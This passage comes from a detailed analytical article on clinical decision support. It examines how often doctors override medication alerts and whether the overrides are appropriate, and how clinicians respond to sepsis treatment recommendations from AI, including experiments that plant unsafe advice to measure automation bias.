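Someone has to read the patient's record to judge whether an override was right. Karen Nanji and colleagues did this for alerts from a three-year period at a 793-bed teaching hospital. According to Becker's Hospital Review, physicians overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs, and about 60% of those overrides were appropriate. But when an alert suggested a different drug because of the patient's kidney function, only 2.2% of overrides were appropriate. For suggestions based on age, the figure was 26.4%.

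Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston did a similar review in six intensive care units, where clinicians overrode 88.5% of alerts. Two pharmacists checked 2,448 of these overrides against written criteria and judged 81.6% appropriate. The result for kidney alerts was nearly the opposite of Nanji's, because half of the overrides concerned electrolytes such as potassium, and the researchers considered those alerts clinically insignificant.

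The Boston researchers also looked for injuries among patients who received the drug, and found 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. This is good evidence that the overrides the pharmacists judged inappropriate were riskier, although 52 of the 56 injuries were only possibly due to the drug, and many were changes in the heart's electrical activity seen on a tracing. The rates also imply that about 43 of the 56 injuries followed appropriate overrides, because there were many more of those, so a bad outcome doesn't show that an override was wrong.

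Doctors who override alerts most often can still be right in most cases. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 primary care clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers including sharp falls in blood pressure and damage to the heart.

### The same override rate in three hospitals

An alert can be sound or mistaken, and the doctor can accept or override it. That gives four possible results:

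| | Sound alert | Mistaken alert |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor accepts | An error is corrected | A good decision gets worse |
| Doctor overrides | An error stands | A good decision stands |

Suppose three hospitals each have 65 alerts, and doctors in each override 49 of them, or 75%. Hospital A's alerts are poor, but its doctors read them carefully. Hospital B's alerts are equally poor, and its doctors pay no attention to what they say. Hospital C's doctors also pay no attention, but its alerts are good.

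| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound alerts accepted | 16 | 4 | 13 |
| Mistaken alerts accepted | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Sound alerts overridden | 0 | 12 | 39 |
| Mistaken alerts overridden | 49 | 37 | 10 |
| Override rate | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 100% | 76% | 20% |

Hospitals A, B and C have the same override rate, but A needs better alerts, C needs to find out why its doctors ignore good ones, and B needs to do both.

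A chart review would identify hospital C, but hospital B could appear to have sensible doctors because 76% of its overrides were right. Doctors who dismiss alerts unread will be right whenever the alert is mistaken, so the 60% and 81.6% in the two chart reviews don't show that doctors were exercising judgement. Reviewers could only show that by also checking the alerts that doctors accepted.

In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers read the records behind 200 alerts that doctors had overridden and 182 that they had not, and found only 28 of the 382 clinically relevant. Even if all 28 were among the 182 that doctors accepted, the other 154 were irrelevant, so a hospital that counted every acceptance as a success would have been wrong about most of them. The researchers had chosen 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often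 overrode, so these alerts were probably worse than average.

### Where alert fatigue comes from

Researchers often treat a high override rate as proof of alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined how to measure fatigue, and that one used the number of alerts. Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

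Ray and colleagues list three mechanisms that others have proposed. A doctor may have too many alerts to think about each one, may stop noticing them, or may stop believing them. All three are more likely when the software raises many alerts for no good reason, which can happen in several ways:

- **One harmless pattern accounts for much of the total.** *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts that the software classed as very severe. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Almost half concerned the same pair of blood thinners, and one cause of false alerts was that the software looked for interactions over too long a period. In Boston, similar alerts appeared when a doctor was replacing one blood thinner with another and the software still counted the old one as active.
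- **The alert reaches the wrong person or comes at the wrong time.** *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check a patient's home medicines. It appears if a physician opens the task before the pharmacist has finished their part of it. The physician can't do much except dismiss it.
- **The hospital loses its own adjustments.** The Boston hospital had spent years removing unhelpful alerts from software it had built itself. When it switched to a commercial system in 2015, the number of alerts rose about fivefold.

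According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alerts can also make overriding a habit, so that doctors miss the true alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert when a visit produced more of them, but Ray and colleagues describe this relationship as inconsistent in earlier studies.

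One proposed measure of alert fatigue, not yet tested, is a lasting fall in the share of alerts that doctors handle appropriately, after allowing for other causes such as a busy season. If doctors handle 60% of alerts appropriately in the first month and 40% a year later, it is reasonable to suspect fatigue. If they have overridden 90% since the first day, the alerts themselves were probably poor.

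Ray and colleagues argue that tired doctors would dismiss every type of alert at a similar rate. The Boston clinicians overrode 97% of kidney alerts but only 2% of alerts about drugs that are dangerous for older patients, so they weren't dismissing everything by reflex. The review included only 21 overrides of the alerts about older patients, but the pharmacists judged most of them wrong, so an alert that is rarely overridden can still need checking.

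Alerts that use more information about the patient may do better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes an alert for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode it 37% of the time, well below the usual rate for drug interaction alerts. They overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such painkillers before, compared with 4% when the patient had not, so prior use apparently influenced their decisions. Whether prior use was a good reason to override depends on how the patient had fared on the painkillers and for how long, which the figures don't show.

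### What "will monitor" means

In many systems, doctors choose their reason for an override from a list. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) covers 7,098 alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. Physicians overrode 92.2% of them. The most common reason was "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%), followed by "Will Adjust the Dose as Recommended" (27.1%).

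A doctor who gives the second reason is partly following the advice, even though the hospital counts it as an override. The first reason may also be sound, since many interactions are safe if someone checks the patient's blood or heart rhythm, but it is also the easiest one to click. O'Sullivan and colleagues found this reason was common across their studies and say it reveals little about alert fatigue. To find out whether the doctor really planned to monitor the patient, the hospital would have to check whether anyone ordered the monitoring.

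The alert in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* recommended treating high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, so the reasons doctors gave for overriding it are closer to those a treatment policy might produce. The alert appeared 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 742 times. In 650 of those cases, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss it with the patient, none of which is a disagreement with the recommendation. A single high reading can be misleading, so waiting to add a drug until the measurement has been repeated is good practice, as long as someone does repeat it.

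Doctors could also press a button to be reminded at the next visit, and did so in 14.6% of cases. Some typed comments with information that the standard reasons leave out. They wrote that another physician was responsible for the blood pressure, that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug, or that they disagreed with the recommendation. A hospital should respond differently to each, for example by sending the alert to the other physician, adding the intolerance to the record, or asking a specialist to review the rule.

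### A trial that made overriding difficult

If doctors dismiss alerts too easily, a hospital can make them harder to dismiss. A *hard stop* blocks the order altogether. In 2006 and 2007, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a "nearly hard stop" in a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals.

The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom told Penn Medicine that this was "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", so there was a strong case for having the alert block the order.

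When a clinician in the alert group ordered the combination, they saw a message that the order could not go through. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, they could get past the message either by stating that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia or by phoning the pharmacist. For the control group, the hospitals kept their existing practice of having a pharmacist call the prescriber about the combination.

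| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Patients with a delay in treatment they needed | 4 | None reported |

The stop changed prescribing far more than ordinary alerts do. But two patients got the antibiotic late and two got warfarin late, and the ethics board ended the trial early. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four was harmed. The board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the stop would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group might be unethical.

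If clinicians in the alert group had behaved like those in the control group, they would have dropped about 26 orders instead of 111. The stop therefore prevented or postponed about 85 prescriptions, but caused four known delays. The reported results cover orders, not bleeds, so they don't show whether the stop did more good than harm. The main measure also counted any abandoned order as a "desired" response, even if the patient needed the drug. About 300 patients a year at these hospitals received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, for example because they had HIV.

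*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* shows a similar pattern at a specialist hospital whose alerts varied in force. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%. The levels also covered different kinds of problems, so the force of the alert doesn't explain the whole difference.

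A hard stop is a poor fit for alerts from a treatment policy. The warfarin alert delayed necessary treatment even though it was based on a well-established danger. A sepsis policy's advice is much less certain, and a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing can't wait while the doctor tries to reach a pharmacist. If the policy is wrong, as it apparently was for the heart bypass patient, the doctor's ability to override it protects the patient.

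### Four ways of using the AI Clinician

Doctors can usually only accept or reject a drug interaction alert. They have more ways to respond to a sepsis policy, which recommends two doses at once and makes new recommendations every few hours. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Venkatesh Sivaraman and colleagues watched 24 intensive care clinicians work with recommendations from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician.

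Each clinician treated four simulated patients based on real records, thinking aloud. They decided the first case without advice. For the other three, they saw a recommendation, two of which came with an explanation. The researchers chose moments when the policy disagreed with most doctors in the records. To keep the analysis simple, they recorded only whether the clinician would start or increase each treatment, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged.

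| Pattern | Clinicians | Decisions with advice | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | Never changed a decision because of the advice |
| Negotiate | 12 | 36 | Often took up part of the advice and changed, rejected or postponed the rest |
| Consider | 3 | 9 | Followed the advice completely in 3 decisions and not at all in 6 |
| Rely | 2 | 6 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time |

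Only the three clinicians in the "consider" group accepted or rejected recommendations as a whole, as an accept-or-override button requires. Negotiation was the most common pattern. In 14 of the 36 decisions made by the clinicians who negotiated, they agreed with the policy's recommendation on fluid or on the vasopressor, but not both. In 12, they considered the specific dose and usually rejected it. One of the policy's fluid levels was 75 millilitres over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her".

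Some clinicians who ignored the advice still felt more confident when it agreed with them, and a larger number felt less sure when it disagreed. These changes in confidence would not appear in a record of their orders.

Overall, clinicians chose the same direction as the policy for both treatments about 42% of the time, compared with 33% when they saw no advice. As in the kidney action team trial, most of the apparent acceptance would have happened anyway. The difference could also be chance, because clinicians made only 24 decisions without advice.

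The advice may also have led clinicians away from the usual treatment. Without it, 63% of decisions matched what most senior physicians chose, and with it, 50% did. Some of that drop would be expected even if the advice had no effect, because the researchers worked out the majority choice from the same unadvised decisions. But of the 36 advised decisions that departed from the majority, only 6 fully matched the policy. In the other 30, the clinician chose neither the usual treatment nor the recommended one.

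The setting was artificial, and the clinicians couldn't examine the patients. Eleven said they would want to examine the patient next, for example by raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help. At a real bedside they would have had more grounds for changing the advice, and possibly less time to think.

### Why half of a recommendation can be worse than none

In the earlier example of fluid followed by a diuretic, patients did worse when doctors carried out only the first step than when they ignored the plan. Two drugs recommended together carry a similar risk, because the best vasopressor dose may depend on how much fluid goes with it. Suppose that, for one group of patients, survival is as follows:

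| | No vasopressor | Low-dose vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Large volume of fluid | 85% (usual treatment) | 82% |
| Small volume of fluid | 78% | 88% (policy's advice) |

A doctor who adds the vasopressor or cuts the large volume of fluid, but not both, leaves patients worse off than either the usual treatment or the full advice would.

Suppose the hospital sends the advice for 1,000 such patients. Doctors follow all of it for 200, add only the vasopressor for 300 and treat 500 as usual. If the hospital counts any change towards the advice as acceptance, survival is 84.4% among the accepted cases and 85% among the overrides, so the advice looks slightly harmful. If it counts only full acceptance, survival among the accepted cases is 88%, and the advice looks good. The hospital can't tell from either figure that the partial acceptances caused the harm. 847 patients survive, whereas 850 would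 have survived without the advice.

A compromise can also be the best choice. A doctor who keeps the large volume because the patient is badly dehydrated is using information that the average in the table leaves out. The policy has predicted values for many of the 25 combinations, not only the one it recommends. The software could therefore show the doctor the predicted value of the compromise, or warn that too few past patients received that combination to estimate it.

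Timing also makes agreement hard to measure. One clinician in the study agreed with a small dose of norepinephrine but wanted to give fluid first and add the drug if there was no response within a couple of hours. Because the AI Clinician works in four-hour steps, the same decision would count as agreement on the vasopressor if the fluid failed and as disagreement if it worked.

### What an override record should contain

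If a record contains only "overridden: will monitor", a reviewer can't tell from it whether the doctor, the alert or neither was at fault. The next table shows what a more useful record might contain for an invented patient with sepsis.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Advice as the doctor saw it | 2:05 p.m.: 75 ml of fluid over four hours and a low dose of norepinephrine |
| Basis for the advice | Version of the policy, predicted survival for each option, number of similar past patients |
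| Plan before the advice | 500 ml of fluid, no vasopressor |
| Information available at the time | Blood pressure falling, lactate result not back yet |
| Order after the advice | 500 ml of fluid now, norepinephrine at 4 p.m. if blood pressure is still low |
| Reason | Blood pressure rose when a nurse lifted the patient's legs |
| What happened next | Fluid finished at 3 p.m., blood pressure normal at 4 p.m., no norepinephrine |

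Reviewers can't tell whether the advice changed a doctor's decision unless they know what the doctor planned before seeing it. The order has to list each drug separately, with its dose and time, so that reviewers can tell whether the doctor accepted part of the advice, refused it or postponed it.

The reason a doctor gives for an override should be a fact that someone can check. If the doctor writes "Blood pressure rose when a nurse lifted the patient's legs", a reviewer can see that the doctor had information the policy lacked. If many doctors give the same reason, the hospital also learns what is missing from the model, although using overrides to retrain the policy carries risks.

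Recording all this by hand would add work for doctors who already get too many alerts. The software can fill in most of the entries, including the advice, the draft order, the available results and the treatment that followed. The doctor would add only the reason, in a few words, and the hospital could ask for it only when the predicted difference between the treatments is large.

Reviewers should judge each decision before they learn how the patient did, using only what the doctor knew at the time. Otherwise they will tend to approve of overrides that ended well. They also need the same record for a sample of accepted alerts, because a doctor may have been wrong to accept one. A hospital can estimate all four results in the earlier table if it reviews 50 overrides and 50 acceptances, chosen at random, but only two if it reviews 100 overrides.

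## Do doctors catch a bad recommendation?

If a policy gives bad advice, the patient depends on a doctor to refuse it. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong, makes doctors less likely to refuse. Hospital records are a poor way to measure how common this bias is, because reviewers have to work out afterwards which advice was wrong. In an experiment, researchers can plant wrong advice and count how many doctors follow it.

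To judge the effect of a bad recommendation, researchers also need to know how often doctors would have made the same mistake alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a program suggested diagnoses while physicians talked to simulated patients. When physicians saw a wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis repeated the mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, they made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40%), because a case that misleads the program can also mislead a doctor. The difference may be due to automation bias, but with so few consultations it could also be due to chance.

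### Thirty-eight doctors in a simulated intensive care unit

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the most realistic test of unsafe sepsis advice, run in a simulation suite at Imperial College London. The room had a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each of 38 intensive care doctors saw six simulated sepsis patients, for a total of 228 trials.

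The doctor first examined the patient and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. A screen then showed the software's recommended doses, and the doctor could revise their own. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. In this study, stopping the advice means answering yes to that last question.

The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation was a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaky heart valves and raised blood pressure. According to a companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors who tested the cases beforehand agreed 93% of the time on which recommendations were safe.

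The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Counting requests for a senior colleague's opinion as well raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%. The paper's abstract compares this 92% with the 29% for safe recommendations, which overstates how well the doctors told the two apart, because only the 92% includes those requests.

An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023), has the same main percentages but some different details:

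| | Preprint, 2023 | Journal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe and safe advice stopped | 83% and 29% | 83% and 29% |
| Rise from 83% to 92% with requests for help | p = 0.027 | p = 0.0823 |
| More requests for help after unsafe advice than after safe advice | p = 0.0017 | p = 0.0051 |
| Junior and senior doctors who asked for help | 65% and 25% | 70% and 28% |

The journal's p-values are about three times the preprint's, as a standard correction for three comparisons would make them, so the rise from 83% to 92% is no longer statistically significant. This matters little, because the 92% consists of the same 63 or so recommendations that doctors stopped, plus about seven that they referred to a colleague. The main uncertainty is whether the colleague would have rejected those seven.

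Stopping a recommendation didn't mean that the doctor was unaffected by it. Doctors changed their own doses in 46% of trials after seeing the advice. The researchers measured its influence as

(final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose)

A doctor who starts at 0.10 micrograms of vasopressor, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.18 has moved a fifth of the way. This fraction didn't differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, but the unsafe doses were further from normal, so a similar fraction can mean a larger change. Vasopressor doses shifted by 0.08 on average after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. The doctors whom unsafe advice influenced most also tended to ask for a second opinion.

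In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the recommendation. Thirty-six of the 38 doctors kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had planned to stop the unsafe recommendation but let it through. Two people are too few for a reliable rate, but the result shows that a colleague can also talk a doctor out of stopping an unsafe recommendation.

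### What these rates mean for 1,000 recommendations

Unsafe advice made up a third of the trials, and no hospital would use a policy that bad. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them unsafe, and doctors stop the same percentages as in the simulation:

| | Doctor stops it | Doctor lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Safe | 284 | 696 | 980 |
| Total | 301 | 699 | 1,000 |

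About 0.5% of the recommendations that doctors let through are unsafe, compared with 2% of all recommendations. But only about one in 18 of the 301 they stop is unsafe. The study's 95% confidence intervals give a range of 2 to 5 unsafe recommendations let through and 206 to 363 safe ones stopped. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because each doctor contributed several trials.

The harm from stopping safe recommendations depends on how much better they are than the doctor's own plan. If each one would raise the patient's chance of survival by 1 percentage point, stopping 284 of them leads to about three more deaths. Stopping the 17 unsafe recommendations would offset those deaths only if each would have lowered the patient's chance of survival by about 17 points, which is plausible for an extreme overdose. If the safe recommendations are no better than the doctor's own plan, stopping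 them only wastes time.

If a senior colleague rejected every unsafe recommendation that doctors asked for help with, doctors would follow fewer than two of the 20 unsafe recommendations. This extra protection requires a senior colleague with time to answer, and at the simulation's rates doctors would ask for help about 364 times per 1,000 recommendations. The software doesn't cause these requests, since doctors wanted help in 40% of trials before they saw any advice.

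Doctors would probably catch a smaller share of unsafe advice in practice than in the experiment. The doctors who took part knew that researchers were watching them and that nobody had yet tested the system on new patients. A doctor who has seen 49 sensible recommendations in a row may look less carefully at the fiftieth. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that using only extreme doses could have inflated the share of unsafe recommendations that doctors stopped. A moderately high dose would be easier to miss.

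### Physicians who did not learn from recoveries

Doctors might still discover a system's mistakes by watching what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians, who each treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. For each patient, the physician first saw a label, supposedly from an AI system, that classed the patient as highly sensitive or less sensitive to a new drug. The physician then decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

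The labels had no effect on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct answer.

| | Effective drug: "highly sensitive" | Effective drug: "less sensitive" | Useless drug: "highly sensitive" | Useless drug: "less sensitive" |
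|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who got the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels both in treating patients and in judging the drug. In the first experiment, they left about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated. Six or seven more of those 13 would have recovered with the drug. In the second, they gave a useless drug to most of the "highly sensitive" patients and concluded that it worked.

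Following the labels also distorted the evidence that physicians saw. With the effective drug, an average physician would have seen about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, but only 14 of the others. This difference arose entirely because the physician treated more of the first group, but it looks like proof that the labels were right. To notice the mistake, a physician would have had to compare the two groups separately among treated and untreated patients. With the useless drug, the physicians left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had few cases from which to learn that the drug made no difference.

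In practice, doctors know far more about their patients than a label, but the task deliberately withheld this knowledge, so trusting the label was not unreasonable at the start. Vinas and colleagues also suggest that the physicians probably assumed someone had validated the system. But this can't fully excuse the final ratings, because by then each physician had seen 60 results. The researchers relied on self-reported information from a survey platform to identify physicians, which is another reason for some caution.

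The experiments don't show that physicians trust AI more than other sources, because no group got the same labels from a person. The researchers had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, using labels not attributed to AI. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong diagnostic advice lowered physicians' accuracy whether it was attributed to an AI system or a radiologist. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

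### Advice steered towards harm

A 2026 preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, reports a much worse result than the simulation. *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, a commentary by the physician Brian Hudes, describes the research. In the study, 225 physicians worked through written cases in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with serious brain and nervous system conditions, and received AI advice on each case. They made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time when the researchers had deliberately steered the advice towards a harmful choice, compared with 2.0% of the time when the advice was aligned.

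The rise of 47 percentage points may overstate the effect of the bad advice, because it compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. If physicians working alone would have made a harmful choice 10% of the time, the steered advice added about 39 points and the aligned advice removed 8. The 49.4% also applies only to the decisions the researchers targeted, so it isn't an estimate of how often ordinary software errors cause harm.

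Only 2 of the 225 physicians detected that someone had manipulated the advice. But physicians avoided the harmful choice in about half of the targeted decisions, so many of them must have ignored or rejected the advice without suspecting manipulation.

Training doesn't seem to fully protect doctors against bad recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and about 70% did. The researchers randomly gave them either error-free suggestions or suggestions containing serious, deliberate mistakes. Those who got the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All 44 had taken the course, so the trial didn't test whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

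Bad advice about sepsis did much less damage in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment from the same group as *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*. The researchers first checked an AI system against the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six of these complex cases each. Five sepsis experts had scored every possible treatment in advance.

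| | Share of choices that were optimal |
|---|---|
| Always following the AI system | 31.8% |
| Physicians without advice | 47.1% |
| Physicians who saw simple recommendations | 56.3% |
| Physicians who saw a less prescriptive kind of advice | 42.9% |

Physicians who saw recommendations that were mostly not optimal did much better than if they had obeyed them. They also did somewhat better than physicians with no advice. This is possible if they recognised many of the good recommendations and used their own judgement for the rest. Had they accepted every optimal recommendation and otherwise chosen as well as unaided physicians, they would have reached about 64%:

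31.8% + 68.2% × 47.1% = 63.9%

The 56.3% is about halfway between this figure and the unaided result. The calculation assumes that physicians find a case equally hard whether or not the system gets it right, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

In a study by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians who saw less prescriptive advice did significantly worse than those who saw a simple recommendation. The researchers had hoped that the less prescriptive advice would help physicians reason for themselves and so protect them from bad recommendations. A definite proposal may be easier to criticise than a looser set of information, although the scores alone can't confirm this.

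### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference between the experiments is how easy the mistake was to see. In the Imperial simulation, the doctors knew roughly what a normal dose looked like, and the unsafe doses were extreme. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, the wrong label could be detected only by comparing dozens of patients. A learned policy can make either kind of mistake. It could recommend a sudden overdose, which is easy to see, or a dose that is slightly too low for every patient with a certain pattern of laboratory results, which is hard to see in any one patient.

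It probably also matters whether doctors decide before they see the advice. The doctors in the simulation had already chosen their doses when they saw it, whereas those who saw the labels had no earlier decision to compare them with. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a researcher named Xu says that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. Many physicians seem to prefer deciding first. In the interviews in *Nothing works without the doctor*, a large proportion said they made their own complete assessment and then used the system's recommendation to question it.

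Doctors who decide first can still change their minds after seeing a recommendation, and they should be free to. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* recorded 1,300 diagnoses from ear images before and after clinicians saw the software's suggestion. They corrected 384 of their mistakes and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. In 104 cases, they rejected a suggestion that differed from their first diagnosis, and their final diagnosis was correct in only 32% of them. The software was usually right in this study, so the greater danger was that clinicians would trust their own opinion too much. Researchers could also check these diagnoses against a right answer, which they usually can't do for a fluid dose in sepsis.

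Time pressure may make bad advice harder to catch, but none of these experiments measured its effect. Festor and colleagues allowed about seven minutes per patient and let doctors take longer if they wished. The doctors had no other patients waiting, and they made one decision for each patient instead of revising the treatment all day. In a busy unit, accepting the displayed dose could be the quickest way to finish a task, but time pressure could also lead a doctor to ignore the screen.

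Colleagues were available in the simulation, at least in principle, whereas the physicians in the online experiments worked alone. Junior doctors asked for help much more often than senior doctors did. Juniors stopped 79% of the unsafe advice themselves, compared with 83% for seniors. They stopped or referred 94%, compared with 91% for seniors. Neither difference in these rates was statistically significant. A junior doctor on a night shift with no senior nearby would lose much of the protection that asking for help provides.

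Experience alone may not fully protect doctors from bad recommendations. According to the radiology paper that describes the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong AI suggestions lowered radiologists' performance on breast images at every level of experience.

The experiments differ in several of these respects at once, as well as in their tasks and definitions of a mistake, so they don't show how much each difference contributes. The 83% and 49.4% figures therefore don't establish that intensive care doctors are better at resisting bad advice than the physicians who read the written cases.

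### What explanations do

An explanation should let a doctor see why a recommendation is wrong. In the Imperial simulation, the screen showed four kinds of explanation: how much better the system rated its choice than the alternatives, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five measurements that mattered most, and the three past cases that most influenced the choice. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the doctors looked, but they worked properly for only 19 of the 38 doctors.

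These doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 960 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) compared with 700. But they didn't look significantly more at the explanations, and they didn't go back to the chart, the monitor or the patient to find out what was wrong. Festor and colleagues conclude that explanations are a doubtful safeguard against unsafe advice.

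This doesn't show that explanations are useless. The doctors had just examined the patient, and a doctor can recognize a tenfold overdose without knowing which measurements led to the recommendation. Explanations would matter more when advice is only slightly wrong, which the experiment didn't test.

Explanations also had little effect when nurses were less certain. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated how worried they were about a series of patients. The software showed the predicted chance of an emergency, notes on the relevant data, both, or neither. Accurate predictions improved the ratings by 50% to 60%, but badly wrong predictions made them much worse, even when the notes didn't support the prediction. Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, said the prediction,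 a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Most participants were undergraduates, so experienced intensive care nurses might have paid more attention to the notes.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, found that explanations of AI advice often increased trust in accurate systems and reduced it in unreliable ones, but sometimes made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect advice. Xu reported particularly strong deference among physicians who read a language model's explanation before deciding. Festor and colleagues note that explanations had not helped physicians identify biased models in medical imaging. They also cite experiments by Nagendran and colleagues (2023), in which AI advice significantly shifted physicians' treatment decisions in written sepsis cases.

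An explanation can help a doctor catch a mistake only if it looks different when the advice is wrong. A list of important measurements often looks the same, because lactate and blood pressure can be at the top for both a good dose and a bad one. A comparison of predicted results can even support the mistake, as it would have for the heart bypass patient. It would have been more useful to show her doctors how many past patients in her condition had received the recommended doses, since hardly any had.

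### When better advice looks like a mistake

A learned policy can improve treatment only if it sometimes recommends something doctors would not have done. Some of those recommendations will look wrong to a good doctor. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma," in which a system's advice may lead to better results on average but is occasionally bad, and doctors aren't given the context they need to tell the good advice from the bad.

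Suppose a policy makes 100 recommendations that most doctors would find surprising. Eighty would help the patient and 20 would do harm, but at the bedside they all look equally strange. If doctors stop 83% of them, the result is:

| | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 66 | 14 |
| Harmful | 17 | 3 |

One recommendation in five was harmful before the doctors checked them, and one in five of those they accepted was still harmful. The doctors rejected 17 harmful treatments and 66 helpful ones. Judging advice by how unusual it looks makes doctors follow less of it without improving the advice they follow.

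The experiments can't show how doctors would handle this problem, because their standard was mostly the opinion of other doctors. The simulation defined unsafe advice as advice that most clinicians would consider inappropriate. In the later sepsis experiment, five experts decided which treatments were optimal. A recommendation better than the experts' choice would have counted as a mistake, and a physician who rejected it would have scored well. It is also hard to interpret the finding that doctors stopped 29% of safe recommendations, because the doctors' own first doses for the same patient varied widely.

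Explanations would help only if they gave doctors a reason to accept an unfamiliar treatment. In the interviews, doctors often fell back on their own judgment when they could no longer follow the system's reasoning. This is sensible when the system is wrong, but it also means they are least likely to follow a policy's most original advice.

A doctor can judge a recommendation better by asking whether the policy leaves out something relevant about the patient. The heart bypass patient's doctors knew that she was recovering from an operation, which gave them a specific reason to reject more fluid. A doctor who rejects early vasopressin only because colleagues usually start it later has no such reason. The vasopressin rule would start the drug in far more patients than doctors do, so its recommendations will often look premature. A doctor can't tell from one patient's response whether the usual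 timing is better.

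## How should a policy be introduced and kept safe in use?

Doctors miss some bad recommendations and reject many good ones, so a hospital can't rely on doctors alone for safety. Before the hospital starts using a policy, its developers can search it for dangerous recommendations and run it on live data without showing the treating doctors the results. Once doctors follow the policy's advice, the advice creates a new problem by changing the records that developers use to compute the next version.

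### Four dangerous mistakes in sepsis

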